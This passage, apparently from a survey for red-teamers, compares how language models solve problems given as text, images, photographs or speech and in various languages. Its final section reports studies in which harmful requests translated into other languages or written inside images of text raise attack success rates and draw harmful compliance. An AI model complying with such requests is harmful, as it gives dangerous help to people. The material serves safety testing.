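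Yuan and colleagues attribute the overall gap to visual understanding because they consider the pictures and the text equivalent. They also think the descriptions fail to preserve some implied relations. But they generated the pictures from descriptions of this kind, so some pictures may have lost the same information. Most remain solvable, since people scored 91%. The models may also find it hard to infer a purchase from "a girl hands coins to a shopkeeper", whether they read the sentence or see the picture. I would be cautious about calling the whole 65-point gap a failure of vision.

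Yuan and colleagues sorted the failures of Gemini-3-Pro, the best model, by cause. In 43% of them, the model misread something visible, such as a count or a label. In 53%, it missed something the pictures implied, and in the other 4% it made a mistake in setting up an equation or calculating. Qwen3.5-122B did the first round of sorting, and people audited the categories. The split between the first two groups is approximate because Qwen3.5-122B solves only about 40% of the problems itself.

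The models also use more than isolated objects and signs. On 219 problems in which the sequence matters, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 25% to 11% when the researchers shuffled the scenes, which suggests that the model was using their order. Shuffling can remove information that the solution needs, so a tester shouldn't count this drop as a new reasoning failure.

### When the image repeats the text

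Adding a screenshot to a typed problem can make a model less accurate, even when the screenshot contains no new information. When Xu and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-Plus both the typed table and the image, it solved 74.8% of the CrossMath puzzles, compared with 92.8% from the table alone. The newer Qwen3.6-Plus did best with both, at 79.6%.

Adding a correct transcript (the table) to the image raised Qwen3.5-Plus's score from 12.4% to 74.8%, which closed 62 points of an 80-point gap. The model still scored 18 points lower than it did with the table alone, although it could have ignored the image. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) mentions a similar result from another benchmark, in which models did worse on the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour with visual context than without it.

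A red-teamer can easily test for this failure by attaching a redundant image to problems that the model already solves. A blank image is also worth trying. If it causes as many failures, the content of the diagram isn't the cause, and the model may behave differently whenever it receives an image.

Redundant figures also create a problem for benchmarks. *MathSight* (2026), a test of university-level mathematics, reports that Qwen3-VL scored higher without images than with them, and also beat GPT-5 without them. The figures may have distracted the model, or the text may have been enough to solve most of the problems. In either case, a high score on such a test is poor evidence that a model can read a figure.

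*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) uses four types of question about the same 540 images, with the goal of making the questions depend on the image. One type is an existing question rewritten to be harder and to require the image, and another is written from the image alone. The researchers also withhold the images from six small open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-9B, to measure how much each model's accuracy depends on seeing them.

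### Photographs of school exercises

A pupil's photograph of a problem may be tilted, blurred or partly in shadow, unlike a rendered image. *MathReal* (2025) contains 2,000 questions based on photographs of school exercises and reports results on 480 of them. Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro, a closed model from ByteDance, had the highest accuracy, at 53.9%, according to the paper's Hugging Face page, *We Keep It Real! A Real Scene Benchmark for Evaluating Math Reasoning* (2025). The comparison covered 40 multimodal models and four text-only ones, all from 2025 or earlier.

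That score doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the photography. The exercises may be hard in themselves, and many also contain figures. MathReal therefore uses six settings to separate perception from reasoning. In one, the model works directly from the photograph. In another, it first transcribes the question, then solves the problem using both the photograph and the transcript. A further setting adds the model's own description of the figure.

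Suppose a model solves 40% of photographed problems directly, 48% when it also has its own transcript of the question, and 49% when it has its own description of the figure as well (these numbers are invented). Transcribing the question evidently helped, while describing the figure made almost no difference. The figure could still be the obstacle, because the model wrote the description and may have got it wrong. To find out, a tester needs a description written by a person who can see the photograph clearly.

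Another approach is to compare each photograph with a clean version of the same page. *MathScape* (2024) did this with GPT-4o and the open-weight LLaVA-OneVision-72B, and concluded that the photographs introduced "additional reasoning challenges". Since the mathematics is the same, "reading challenges" would be a more natural description, unless the model reads both versions equally well and still solves fewer problems from the photographs.

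### Answering when the figure is missing

If an upload fails, the model may receive a question about a diagram without the diagram, and it should ask for the missing image. If the question is how long a tank takes to drain, a model that answers "30 minutes" has made up the tank's capacity or its drainage rate, and a pupil can't tell. Even a correct answer is a failure, because it can't follow from the problem as given and may come from memory or a convenient assumption.

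Croteau and Heffernan had six closed models attempt each of the 376 problems that need their figure, three times with the figure and three times without. With the figure, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 57.7% of the problems in at least two of the three attempts, o3 solved 52.4%, GPT-4.1 42.6% and Grok 4 40.2%. GPT-4o and Grok 2 solved about a third.

Without the figure, every model declined to answer in at least 95% of its attempts. This is reassuring, but the test made it easy to decline because each response had to state whether the problem was solvable. A pupil who only asks for the answer doesn't prompt the model to consider this, so the rate of invented answers could be higher in ordinary use.

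The models answered in only 198 of 6,768 attempts, and 101 of those answers were correct. Croteau and Heffernan call the correct ones "lucky-correct", but about half is a surprisingly high success rate for problems that supposedly can't be solved. They had already reviewed such cases and reclassified six problems that could be solved from the text alone. In some of the others, the model may have made a reasonable guess, for example that a shape was symmetrical. The models may also have seen some of the exercises in training.

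Declining to answer is also a failure when the model has the figure. Grok 4 declined 32% of the time in that condition, and o4-mini declined 11% of the time. Testing only without the figure would have ranked Grok 4 first, since it declined 98.9% of those attempts. Testers need both conditions to tell a model that notices the missing figure from one that often declines anyway.

The researchers also read the solutions to 83 problems that only the reasoning models or only the other models ever solved. Only the reasoning models solved 68 of these. The failed solution misread the figure in 58 of those 68 cases, but 15 of the successful solutions also misread it and still reached the right answer.

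### Spoken problems

A model can receive speech as a transcript from a separate recogniser, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash does, or directly as audio. With direct audio, an encoder turns the sound into vectors that the language model processes, much as a vision encoder does with an image.

Failures are harder to trace when the model processes audio directly, because there is no intermediate transcript to check. The tester can ask the model for a transcript in a separate run, but it may recognize the speech more accurately when transcribing than when solving the problem. Images pose the same difficulty. With access to the weights, the tester can also compare the model's activations on the spoken and typed versions.

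*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025), or VERA, tests voice systems on mathematics, science, factual questions, web research and long contexts. Its items are text problems rewritten for speech, intended to keep the reasoning equally difficult. VERA defines the voice gap as the difference in accuracy between text and voice on the same tasks, but the text score comes from a model built for accuracy and the voice score from a system built for conversation.

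VERA uses this baseline because a voice model still favours speed when it receives typed input, so comparing its typed and spoken scores would not show the accuracy that its developers gave up for quick replies. The baseline suits a user deciding whether to type a hard problem or say it aloud. For a red-teamer, though, the result mixes the effect of the audio with differences in model size, training and time to think. VERA acknowledges that it can't isolate the effect of modality, because it compares commercial systems with different designs.

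VERA's gap is therefore not a modality gap as defined here, which requires testing the same model in both modalities. Testers with an open-weight audio model can measure that gap directly by giving it typed and spoken problems with the same limit on reasoning, then varying the limit separately. Suppose the model solves 90% of typed problems with a long reasoning trace, 78% with a short one, and 74% of spoken problems with a short one. Shortening the trace lowers the score by 12 points, and switching to speech lowers it by another 4. Comparing only the first and last scores would attribute all 16 points to speech.

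Formulas create a difficulty that ordinary word problems don't have, because speech leaves out the brackets. "One over *x* plus two" can mean either of these:

$$\frac{1}{x} + 2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{x+2}$$

When spoken, "one over *x* plus two" can mean 1/*x* + 2 or 1/(*x* + 2). If *x* is 2, the first is 2.5 and the second is 0.25. A model can therefore pick the wrong one without mishearing the question or reasoning badly. A speaker can remove the ambiguity with a longer phrase, such as "one divided by the whole of *x* plus two", or with a pause, but a speech recogniser may drop the pause from the transcript.

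Rewriting a formula for speech can also change how hard the problem is. A long expression takes many words to say, and familiar notation turns into an unusual sentence. The tester should type out the spoken wording and run that too. If the model solves the original formula but fails the typed wording, the rewriting caused the failure. If it solves the typed wording but fails the recording, the audio caused it. The tester should also record more than one speaker, because a single accent or a mispronounced number could otherwise look like a general weakness with speech.

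## What happens when the problem is both outside English and in an image?

The model in the first section's example solves 92% of typed English problems, 80% of the same problems typed in Swahili, and 85% of the English problems when they are photographed. Seeing the problems in Swahili lowers its score by 12 points, and seeing them in photographs lowers it by 7. If the two losses add up, the model should solve 73% of the Swahili problems when they are photographed, but suppose it solves only 61%.

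| | Typed | Photograph | Modality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92 | 85 | 7 |
| Swahili | 80 | 61 | 19 |
| Language gap | 12 | 24 | |

The interaction is the modality gap in the other language minus the modality gap in English. If *T* is accuracy on typed problems, *V* is accuracy on images, and the subscripts stand for the other language and English, then

$$\text{interaction} = (T_L - V_L) - (T_E - V_E)$$

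In the example, it is 19 − 7 = 12 points. Subtracting the two language gaps also gives 12 because it uses the same four numbers, so "photographs make Swahili harder" and "Swahili makes photographs harder" are the same finding.

A large interaction can come from a single missing skill. For example, a model may understand typed Thai and read printed English but fail to recognise printed Thai. In an extreme case, the earlier example of 45 runs, the model solved the problem every time in typed Kazakh and in the English photograph but never in the Kazakh photograph, so the interaction on that problem was 100 points.

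A small interaction can occur because the model already fails most of the typed problems, which leaves less room for photographs to lower its score. If it solved only 30% of the typed Swahili problems and 28% of the photographed ones, its modality gap in Swahili would be 2 points and the interaction would be −5.

To measure how language and modality interact, a study must test the same problems in all four combinations: English and non-English, each in text and in images. *Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) compares text-only problems with problems that include a figure, using Kangaroo mathematics competition papers set by four countries. But Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) point out in *M3Kang* that different countries choose different problems. A difference in results between languages may therefore only reflect that choice.

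*GanitBench* (2025) takes questions in Hindi and English from two Indian examinations, JEE Advanced and the CBSE board papers for classes 10 and 12. It uses untranslated sources, so machine translation errors can't explain a low score in Hindi. To measure whether Hindi and image input together lower scores by more than the sum of their separate effects, a tester would still have to run each question in both languages, as typed text and as an image.

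### When the question text is inside the image

*Benchmarking and Boosting Multilingual Capabilities of LVLMs via OCR-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests questions in English and other languages, both as typed text and as images. Its benchmark, PM4Bench, includes 1,730 college-level multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese, Russian, Hungarian, Serbian, Czech and Arabic. In the typed setting, the model receives the question as text and any pictures separately. In the image setting, it receives one screenshot of a web page that contains the pictures and all the words. The layout is the same in every language.

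The questions cover many subjects, so a model may get one wrong because it doesn't know a fact. This affects the interaction less than it affects a language gap, because a model that lacks the fact will usually fail the question both as text and as an image, and the failure then cancels out of the modality gap.

The current version of the study includes models from 2026. For each model, it reports the average over the ten languages and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across languages divided by the average. Multiplying the two gives the standard deviation in points. All the models in the table are open-weight except GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

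| Model | Average, typed | Average, image | Spread, typed | Spread, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.2 | 78.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 72.9 | 69.0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 65.0 | 61.5 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 64.0 | 60.5 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 38.6 | 34.9 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.5 | 48.3 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| GLM-4.5V | 55.0 | 47.0 | 3.0 | 12.8 |

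Gao and colleagues tested ten models in ten languages, and for every model, the spread in scores between languages grew when the words were moved into the image. The loss therefore depends on the language, since losing the same number of points in every language would have left the spread unchanged. A ten-language average can't show how large this interaction between language and modality is in any one language, but with the text in the image, models consistently scored lower in Arabic and Thai than in English and Chinese.

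Testing only typed questions would have missed this. Qwen3-VL-32B's results vary slightly less between languages than the 235-billion-parameter version's when the questions are typed, but 50% more when the words are in the image.

### Is character recognition the cause?

Gao and colleagues conclude that character recognition is a key bottleneck. Their best evidence is that models scored higher when given the correct text of the question along with the screenshot. Qwen3-VL-8B's average rose from 34.9% to 41.8%, and its spread fell from 7.6 points to about 1.7. The 235-billion-parameter version's average rose from 61.5% to 67.0%. If the models had read the screenshots correctly but reasoned badly in Thai or Arabic, the text should not have helped so much.

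With the added text, both models scored slightly higher than in the typed setting, so the text did more than replace words they had failed to read. Receiving the question twice may have helped. In CrossMath, by contrast, a redundant image lowered the score.

Gao and colleagues also tested reading directly, using images of 20 lines of unrelated words that shrink from size 40 to size 2. The score is 40 minus the size at which the first error occurs. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 30.4, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking 16.0 and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking 1.5. For most models, reading scores across the ten languages correlated strongly with scores on the other tasks. This proves little about whether poor reading causes the other errors, because a model that has seen more Chinese than Thai is probably better at both reading Chinese and answering questions in it. The reading test is also harsher than an ordinary question,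 where context helps a model guess an unclear word. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking usually made a mistake in the largest lines, yet it answered a third of the questions in screenshots.

The third piece of evidence is a training experiment that Gao and colleagues describe as a causal intervention. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on generated images of text in several languages, with one reward for accurate transcription and another for outputs of suitable length without repetition.

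| Training reward | Reading score | Questions, typed | Questions, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5 | 38.6 | 34.9 |
| Length and format only | 2.4 | 42.1 | 36.8 |
| Transcription only | 8.1 | 38.9 | 26.7 |
| Both | 8.2 | 46.8 | 40.8 |

With both rewards, the model improved more on typed questions than on screenshots. Better reading may have helped with labels in the pictures that came with the typed questions, but it can't have helped with the typed words. With the transcription reward alone, the model read much better but solved fewer questions in images. Gao and colleagues attribute this drop to the model no longer writing out its reasoning. The experiment shows that developers can improve reading without sacrificing reasoning, but it's poor evidence that poor reading held the model back.

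It also did little to even out scores across languages on these questions. For screenshots, the spread between languages went from 7.6 to 7.8 points. The coefficient of variation fell from 0.218 to 0.190, but only because the average score rose.

### Competition problems in low-resource languages

PM4Bench's ten languages all have more training text than Swahili. M3Kang, from January 2026, covers 108 languages, and Torres-Camps and colleagues tested models in 16 of them. Its 1,747 multiple-choice problems come from the Kangaroo competition for school pupils. The researchers translated the Catalan papers into English, then translated the English into the other languages. The English set has 932 problems with a figure and 815 without.

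Every M3Kang prompt contained the translated problem twice, as typed text and as an image of the whole problem, so a model that couldn't read printed Swahili could rely on the typed version. The results show language gaps when an image is present, but not whether those gaps differ between typed problems and problems in images.

The table groups the languages by their share of the web. The low-resource group consists of Afrikaans, Swahili, Maltese, Lingala and Tsonga.

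| Model | English | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open-weight) | 40.0 | 32.1 | 30.1 | 22.0 |
| Kimi-Thinking-2506 (open-weight) | 50.5 | 45.8 | 46.7 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4o | 43.7 | 41.5 | 43.7 | 36.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.1 | 63.3 | 63.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4 | 76.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 |

Kimi-Thinking-2506 is a 16-billion-parameter model from June 2025, far smaller than today's leading open-weight models. Its accuracy fell by half between English and the low-resource languages, where it did little better than guessing among five options. It beat GPT-4o by 7 points in English but trailed it by 12 in the low-resource group, so choosing between them based on an English test would have meant using the worse model for Swahili. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy hardly changed across languages. For all the other capable models, accuracy rose with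 a language's presence on the web, and the relationship was stronger in smaller models.

Torres-Camps and colleagues compared problems with and without figures in English only. Every model that did better than guessing was more accurate on the text-only problems at every school level. The two groups contain different problems, so this isn't a modality gap in the sense used here. More than half of the problems with figures are geometry, compared with 11% of those without. But even within geometry and within logic, the models did better on the text-only problems. Pupils who sat the 2024 papers found the problems with figures easier, so these problems are not harder for everyone.

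A tester could fill in the missing cells from the published data. Each of the 815 text-only problems exists both as typed text and as an image of that text, in English and in every language for which its translation passed the quality filter. Testing a model on each form separately, in English and in Swahili, would give all four accuracies on the same problems.

### Comparison with students

The organisers in Catalonia supplied results for more than 68,000 participants aged 10 to 18 in the 2024 competition. Torres-Camps and colleagues used these results to work out where each model would have ranked. The table shows the percentage of participants each model would have beaten at three of the eight levels, which run from 0 for the youngest to 7 for the oldest.

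| Model and language | Level 0 | Level 3 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Thinking-2506, English | 47 | 97 | 95 |
| Kimi-Thinking-2506, low-resource | 11 | 42 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, English | 87 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, low-resource | 88 | 99.7 | 99.9 |

At level 6, Kimi would have ranked among the best students in English and among the weakest in the low-resource languages. These ranks are rough because the 2024 data include only 114 problems, about 14 per level, so one more correct answer can move a model past many students. The students read the problems in a language they knew, so the low-resource row doesn't compare Kimi with students who took the test in Swahili or Tsonga. There are no results for such students.

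Relative to students, both models did worst on the problems for the youngest. The greater number of figures at the lower levels doesn't fully explain this, since most models were also more accurate on figure problems at the higher levels. After inspecting the problems by hand, Torres-Camps and colleagues suggest that figures at lower levels mainly test careful observation, while at higher levels the text contains more of the information needed, so a model can often reason without relying on the picture. Red-teamers looking for visual failures might therefore find more of them with problems for ten-year-olds than with olympiad geometry.

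### Adding an English translation

Torres-Camps and colleagues also tried to close the language gap. They translated each question into English with a separate model and gave Qwen2.5-VL both versions along with the image. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this cut the gap between high- and low-resource languages from 12.3 to 3.1 points. For the 3-billion-parameter one, it fell from 7.1 to 2.5. Accuracy came close to the English level. (The main results put the larger model's original gap at 10 points instead of 12.3, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.)

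They conclude that small models in low-resource languages are limited mainly by language understanding rather than reasoning. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' experiment on typed problems, in which an English restatement closed most of Qwen3-4B's gap in Swahili. A larger translation model helped only slightly.

Two alternatives did worse. One added translations into English, Spanish, German and French separately and took a majority vote over the answers. The other used steering, which shifted the activations towards English in the early layers and back in later ones. Steering needs no translation model, but it beat the unmodified model only in low-resource languages. The steered 7-billion-parameter model also did far worse than the 3-billion-parameter one with translations. In a trial on German MGSM problems, leaving out the shift back cut average accuracy from 61% to 25%. Steering the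 image activations as well as the text activations also lowered accuracy.

The translation remedy is less certain to work for a photograph. M3Kang gave the translator clean typed text, but a pupil who photographs a Swahili worksheet has no typed text, so some component must first extract the text from the image. If it misreads a word, the error will end up in the translation, in fluent English. The remedy may therefore help least when the main obstacle is printed text in the pupil's language.

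### Ten variants of each problem

A model with a steady average score across languages may still fail different versions of the same problem. *Sci-Rho* (June 2026) tests for this with 606 secondary-school templates (199 in mathematics, 195 in physics, 137 in chemistry, 52 in computer science and 23 in biology). Each template is a program that draws an image and calculates the answer. Azmi and colleagues generated ten variants of each template in each of seven languages (English, Indonesian, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Kazakh and Swahili) and ran 17 models on the resulting 42,420 problems. Native speakers checked the translations.

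*Sci-Rho* changes the language of the typed question but leaves any words in the image in English. Every problem also needs its image, so there is no text-only version for comparison. *Sci-Rho* therefore measures the language gap only for Kazakh questions about figures with English labels.

In the table, the first figure in each cell is average accuracy and the second is worst-case accuracy over the ten variants.

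| Model | English | Chinese | Kazakh | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 89.4 / 73.6 | 88.8 / 74.0 | 90.2 / 75.6 | 88.7 / 74.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83.6 / 57.0 | 82.8 / 48.2 | 81.3 / 47.8 | 82.3 / 53.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 82.6 / 45.1 | 80.3 / 41.1 | 81.3 / 44.1 | 79.9 / 44.4 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 60.0 / 22.4 | 56.0 / 18.6 | 54.3 / 14.9 | 43.5 / 9.8 |

Average accuracy does not fall by as much as 3 points in any of the six other languages for either Qwen3.5 model, but it falls by 16.5 points in Swahili for InternVL3.5-14B.

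The two Qwen3.5 models differ by 1 point in average accuracy in English but by 12 points in worst-case accuracy, with the smaller model ahead. In chemistry, the 122-billion-parameter model averages 88.0% but gets all ten variants right on only 43.1% of the templates. Azmi and colleagues think this model generally does worse because it uses only 10 billion of its parameters at a time. They ran both models with extended reasoning switched off, so the difference may not hold when it is on.

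Qwen3.5-27B's worst-case accuracy falls by about 9 points in Chinese and Kazakh, although its average accuracy barely changes. The average may be hiding a real weakness, but there are three reasons for doubt. The overall scores weight the five subjects equally, so one of the 23 biology templates moves the worst-case score by almost a point. The model also fails a template if it gets one answer out of ten wrong, even by chance. Finally, its worst-case accuracy is higher in Swahili than in Chinese, whereas a lack of training text should hurt Swahili more. A tester could settle the question by rerunning the templates that the model solved in English but failed in Chinese.

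Azmi and colleagues calculate worst-case accuracy separately for each language. A stricter measure would require the model to solve a template in all ten variants and all seven languages. Qwen3.5-27B would score at most 47.8%, its worst-case accuracy in Kazakh, and probably well below that.

### Errors and attention

Azmi and colleagues read GPT-5.4's answers on 52 English templates that it had failed. In 63.5% of them, it had misread a value in the figure or miscounted objects. They attribute another 28.8% to what they call knowledge errors, such as using a theorem that doesn't apply or making an assumption the problem doesn't state. The remaining 7.7% were calculation errors.

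The type of variation also mattered. New numbers caused errors in 5.5% of the variants that used them, while new colours, such as that of a chemical solution, caused errors in 37% of only 100 variants. Changes of shape and pattern accounted for over half of the wrong answers. If GPT-5.4 makes most of its mistakes reading the figure, and the figure is the same in every language, that may be why the language of the question hardly affects its score.

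One of the failures is hard to classify. The image shows a parabola and a straight line that cuts it at A and B, and the task is to find where the tangent to the curve is parallel to that line. On any parabola, this point lies halfway between A and B horizontally. In one variant, GPT-5.4 averaged the two horizontal coordinates and correctly answered −0.40. In another, where the correct answer was 0.01, it started the same calculation but then treated A and B as roughly symmetrical about zero and got the answer wrong. Azmi and colleagues interpret this as a visual impression overriding an exact calculation. Answers must be within 1% of the correct value, so an answer of 0 would be marked wrong even though it is only 0.01 away.

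Azmi and colleagues also measured attention in the last layer of an open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. They took the average attention that the model paid to each token of the image, *A*<sub>I</sub>, and to each token of the question, *A*<sub>T</sub>, and calculated

$$\text{image attention ratio} = \frac{A_I}{A_I + A_T}$$

The ratio was lowest for Chinese questions and highest for Kazakh and Hindi ones. Azmi and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on the image when it is less familiar with the language.

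The ratio may instead reflect how many tokens the model splits the text into. Suppose a question receives 20% of the attention and the image 30%, spread over 300 tokens. If the question has 50 tokens, each gets 0.4% and each image token gets 0.1%, so the ratio is 0.20. If the same question takes 100 tokens in another language, each gets 0.2% and the ratio rises to 0.33, although the model divides its attention between question and image as before. Models tend to split Kazakh and Hindi into more tokens than Chinese. Comparing total attention instead of the average per token would remove the effect of length. Swahili also fits the familiarity explanation poorly, because it was the model's weakest language (60.1%, compared with 66.2% in Kazakh) but didn't have one of the highest ratios.

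### Why do M3Kang and Sci-Rho disagree?

*M3Kang* finds large performance gaps between languages in open-weight models, while *Sci-Rho* finds small ones in the larger open-weight models it tests. The two tests differ in several ways at once.

| | M3Kang | *Sci-Rho* |
|---|---|---|
| Largest open-weight model | 16 billion parameters | 122 billion parameters |
| Languages with least web text | Maltese, Lingala, Tsonga | Kazakh, Swahili |
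| Text in the image | Translated | English |
| Instructions to the model | In the language of the question | In English, with reasoning required in English |
| Translation check | Automatic, except for English | Native speakers |

The choice of models probably explains most of the disagreement. A strong enough model does well on both tests: Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap was about 1 point in M3Kang's low-resource languages and less than half a point in *Sci-Rho*'s Swahili. Among the open-weight models in *Sci-Rho*, which were all tested on the same problems, the Swahili gap ranges from about 1 point for Qwen3.5-27B to more than 16 for InternVL3.5-14B. Size isn't the only factor, because InternVL3.5-8B loses 11 points, less than the 14B version. Newer models may also have been trained on more text in other languages. No open-weight model's language gap can be compared across the two tests. Both include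 Gemma 3 models, but M3Kang ran these only in English, where they scored below chance.

The choice of languages also affects the scores. Swahili is the only language that M3Kang's low-resource group shares with *Sci-Rho*. By M3Kang's figures, Swahili has about 280 times as much text on the web as Tsonga, so an average that includes Tsonga and Lingala is likely to be lower than a score in Swahili alone.

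Poor translations could have widened M3Kang's gaps, because a model may fail a garbled question even if it could solve the original. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75.4% of the problems in the low-resource languages, nearly as many as in English, so most of the translations must have been clear enough unless it could repair garbled questions. They may still contain awkward wording that a weaker model can't handle.

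The language of the text in the images probably explains less than one might expect. *Sci-Rho* labels its figures in English, so models don't need to read Kazakh in them. But M3Kang also provided the question as typed text, so the models it tested rarely had to rely on text in the images either.

The language the model reasons in may matter more. *Sci-Rho* required the model to reason in English. M3Kang's instructions were in the language of the question and asked the model to explain its reasoning under a heading in that language, which may have led it to reason in Swahili on the Swahili questions. When Luo and colleagues steered Distill-Qwen-32B away from English in this way on typed problems, its score fell by 10 points on average.

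The simplest way to separate these causes is to run one small model, such as Qwen3-VL-8B, on both tests in Swahili, and then change only the instruction about which language to reason in. A tester could also use *Sci-Rho* to measure the effect of printed text, because programs draw nearly all of its images. The tester could translate the labels into Kazakh, keep the problems and the typed question the same, and compare the results with those for the English labels.

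## How do reasoning failures affect safety tests in other languages and formats?

Poor comprehension can make a model appear safer in languages it understands less well. If a model misreads a harmful request in Swahili, it usually gives a harmless answer, which most safety tests count as a pass, whereas misreading a maths problem usually leads to a wrong answer.

Safety tests typically report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a response judged harmful. Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Swahili, then sorts the responses into three groups (the numbers are invented).

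| Language | Refused | Misunderstood | Complied | Attack success rate | Complied, among requests understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70 | 0 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| Swahili | 15 | 65 | 20 | 20% | 57% |

By attack success rate, the model is safer in Swahili. But it understood only 35 of the Swahili requests and complied with 20 of them, so when it understands a request, it is almost twice as likely to comply in Swahili. (The 35 may be the most simply worded ones, so the fairest comparison uses only requests that the model understood in both languages.)

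The 20% still correctly measures how often Swahili requests get a harmful answer today, but it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work. A user can translate the request into English, and the next version of the model may read Swahili better without refusing more often.

### Harmful requests that the model can't read

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found this effect in two open vision-language models, PALO and PARROT. Both learned other languages mainly from multilingual instructions added late in training. The study tested them on harmful requests in up to 12 languages, either typed or written inside an image.

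With typed requests, the two models gave unsafe responses 24% to 33% of the time in languages they handled well, such as English and Spanish. PALO's rate was only 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, where it rarely refused and instead described things that weren't in the picture or repeated filler text. With requests written in images, its unsafe rate was 35% for English text and 0% to 4% for Bengali, Hindi and Urdu, again with almost no refusals. Malik and colleagues use the term "safety-by-failure" for low unsafe rates that come from such failures rather than from refusals.

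The newer open-weight model Qwen3-VL showed the opposite pattern for typed requests. Its unsafe rate was 3% in English, 13% in Hindi and 16% in Bengali. Malik and colleagues conclude that the model understands the requests and that its refusals come from genuine safety training.

The evidence for this second conclusion is weaker. When the request was in an image, Qwen3-VL gave unsafe responses 5% to 16% of the time and refused 4% to 21% of the time, so at least 63% of its responses were neither. Some of these may be harmless answers to requests that can be answered safely, and others may be misreadings of the request. PALO is also built on the much older Llama 2, so the comparison can't show that adding other languages earlier in training made the difference.

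### Harmful requests shown as images of text

In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) reported an apparently opposite result. They translated harmful English requests into six other languages and sent them to three models, both as typed text and as images of plain black text on a white background. The table shows the results for English and Slovenian. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the refusal rate, both in per cent.

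| Model | English, typed | English, image | Slovenian, typed | Slovenian, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (closed) | 1 / 87 | 5 / 81 | 2 / 79 | 21 / 54 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11 / 74 | 4 / 84 | 5 / 73 | 22 / 53 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 2 / 87 | 3 / 86 | 9 / 75 | 29 / 52 |

Moving the request into an image raised the attack success rate by 17 to 20 points in Slovenian, while in English it made little difference or lowered the rate. Derner and Batistič report that the effect was generally largest in the lower-resource languages (Slovenian, Czech and Valencian). But Llama 4 Scout's rate in Valencian rose only from 3% to 6%, and GPT-4.1-mini's rate with images was higher in German (19%) than in Czech (15%).

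### Can both results be right?

The two results are compatible if a model's ability to read a language improves before its safety training covers that language. A model that can't read printed Bengali neither complies nor refuses. One that reads printed Slovenian, but learned to refuse mostly from typed English, complies more often. Broader safety training would make it refuse more often. If so, attack success rises and then falls as a model improves, with PALO at the start of the curve and the three models in *Beyond Words* further along.

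The languages tested fit this explanation. *Beyond Words* used only languages written in the Latin alphabet, which any model that reads English can read, whereas PALO's unsafe rate fell close to zero in other scripts. Neither study tested the explanation directly, though. A tester could show images of Bengali text to Qwen2-VL-72B and images of Slovenian text to PALO, and ask each model in a separate run to translate the text.

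The best evidence so far comes from typed requests. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave ten models harmful requests in seven languages. Each request came with a link to an English web page with relevant harmful content, which the model could fetch before answering. A separate run tested comprehension by asking the model to summarise the request's goal in English.

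Four open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99% of English requests, but only 10% to 48% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. In requests where they fetched the page, their average rate of harmful answers fell from 64% in English to 53% in these four languages. Refusals stayed at about 25%, while failed answers rose from 8% to 22%.

The larger open-weight models and the four closed ones understood 60% to 95% of the requests in the same four languages. The closed models' rate of harmful answers rose from 47% to 61%. Among the larger open-weight models, Qwen-3.5-27B's rate rose from 35% in English to between 43% and 55% in the other languages, while Gemma-4-31B's showed no clear trend. The same requests in the same languages thus made models that understood them poorly look safer and made most of the stronger models look less safe, as the explanation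 predicts.

Models can give harmful answers even to requests they misunderstand. When the small models failed to identify the goal of a request in a lower-resource language, they still gave a harmful answer 54% of the time, excluding copyright requests. They could probably repeat material from the English page without understanding the question. All ten models also fetched the page more often when the harmful request was in another language, averaging 67% of the time compared with 47% in English. A test that scores only the final answers doesn't detect this change.

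Telling a refusal from a failure also takes judgement. When Nawal and colleagues required the small models to answer in Chinese or Hindi, an automated audit classed 40% of the non-harmful answers as refusals and 51.5% as failures or answers that declined because of the language. A model may be vague on purpose, and if vague, generic answers don't count as failures, the second figure drops to 34.5%.

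A low attack success rate outside English can also reflect real safety rather than a failure to understand the prompt. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found 22 that were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok. In an audit, only 2.2% of Grok's responses showed incomprehension, and after correcting for these, English was still 6 to 9 points less safe than every low-resource language. A tester therefore has to measure comprehension before attributing a low rate to poor comprehension.

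### US English and Mexican Spanish

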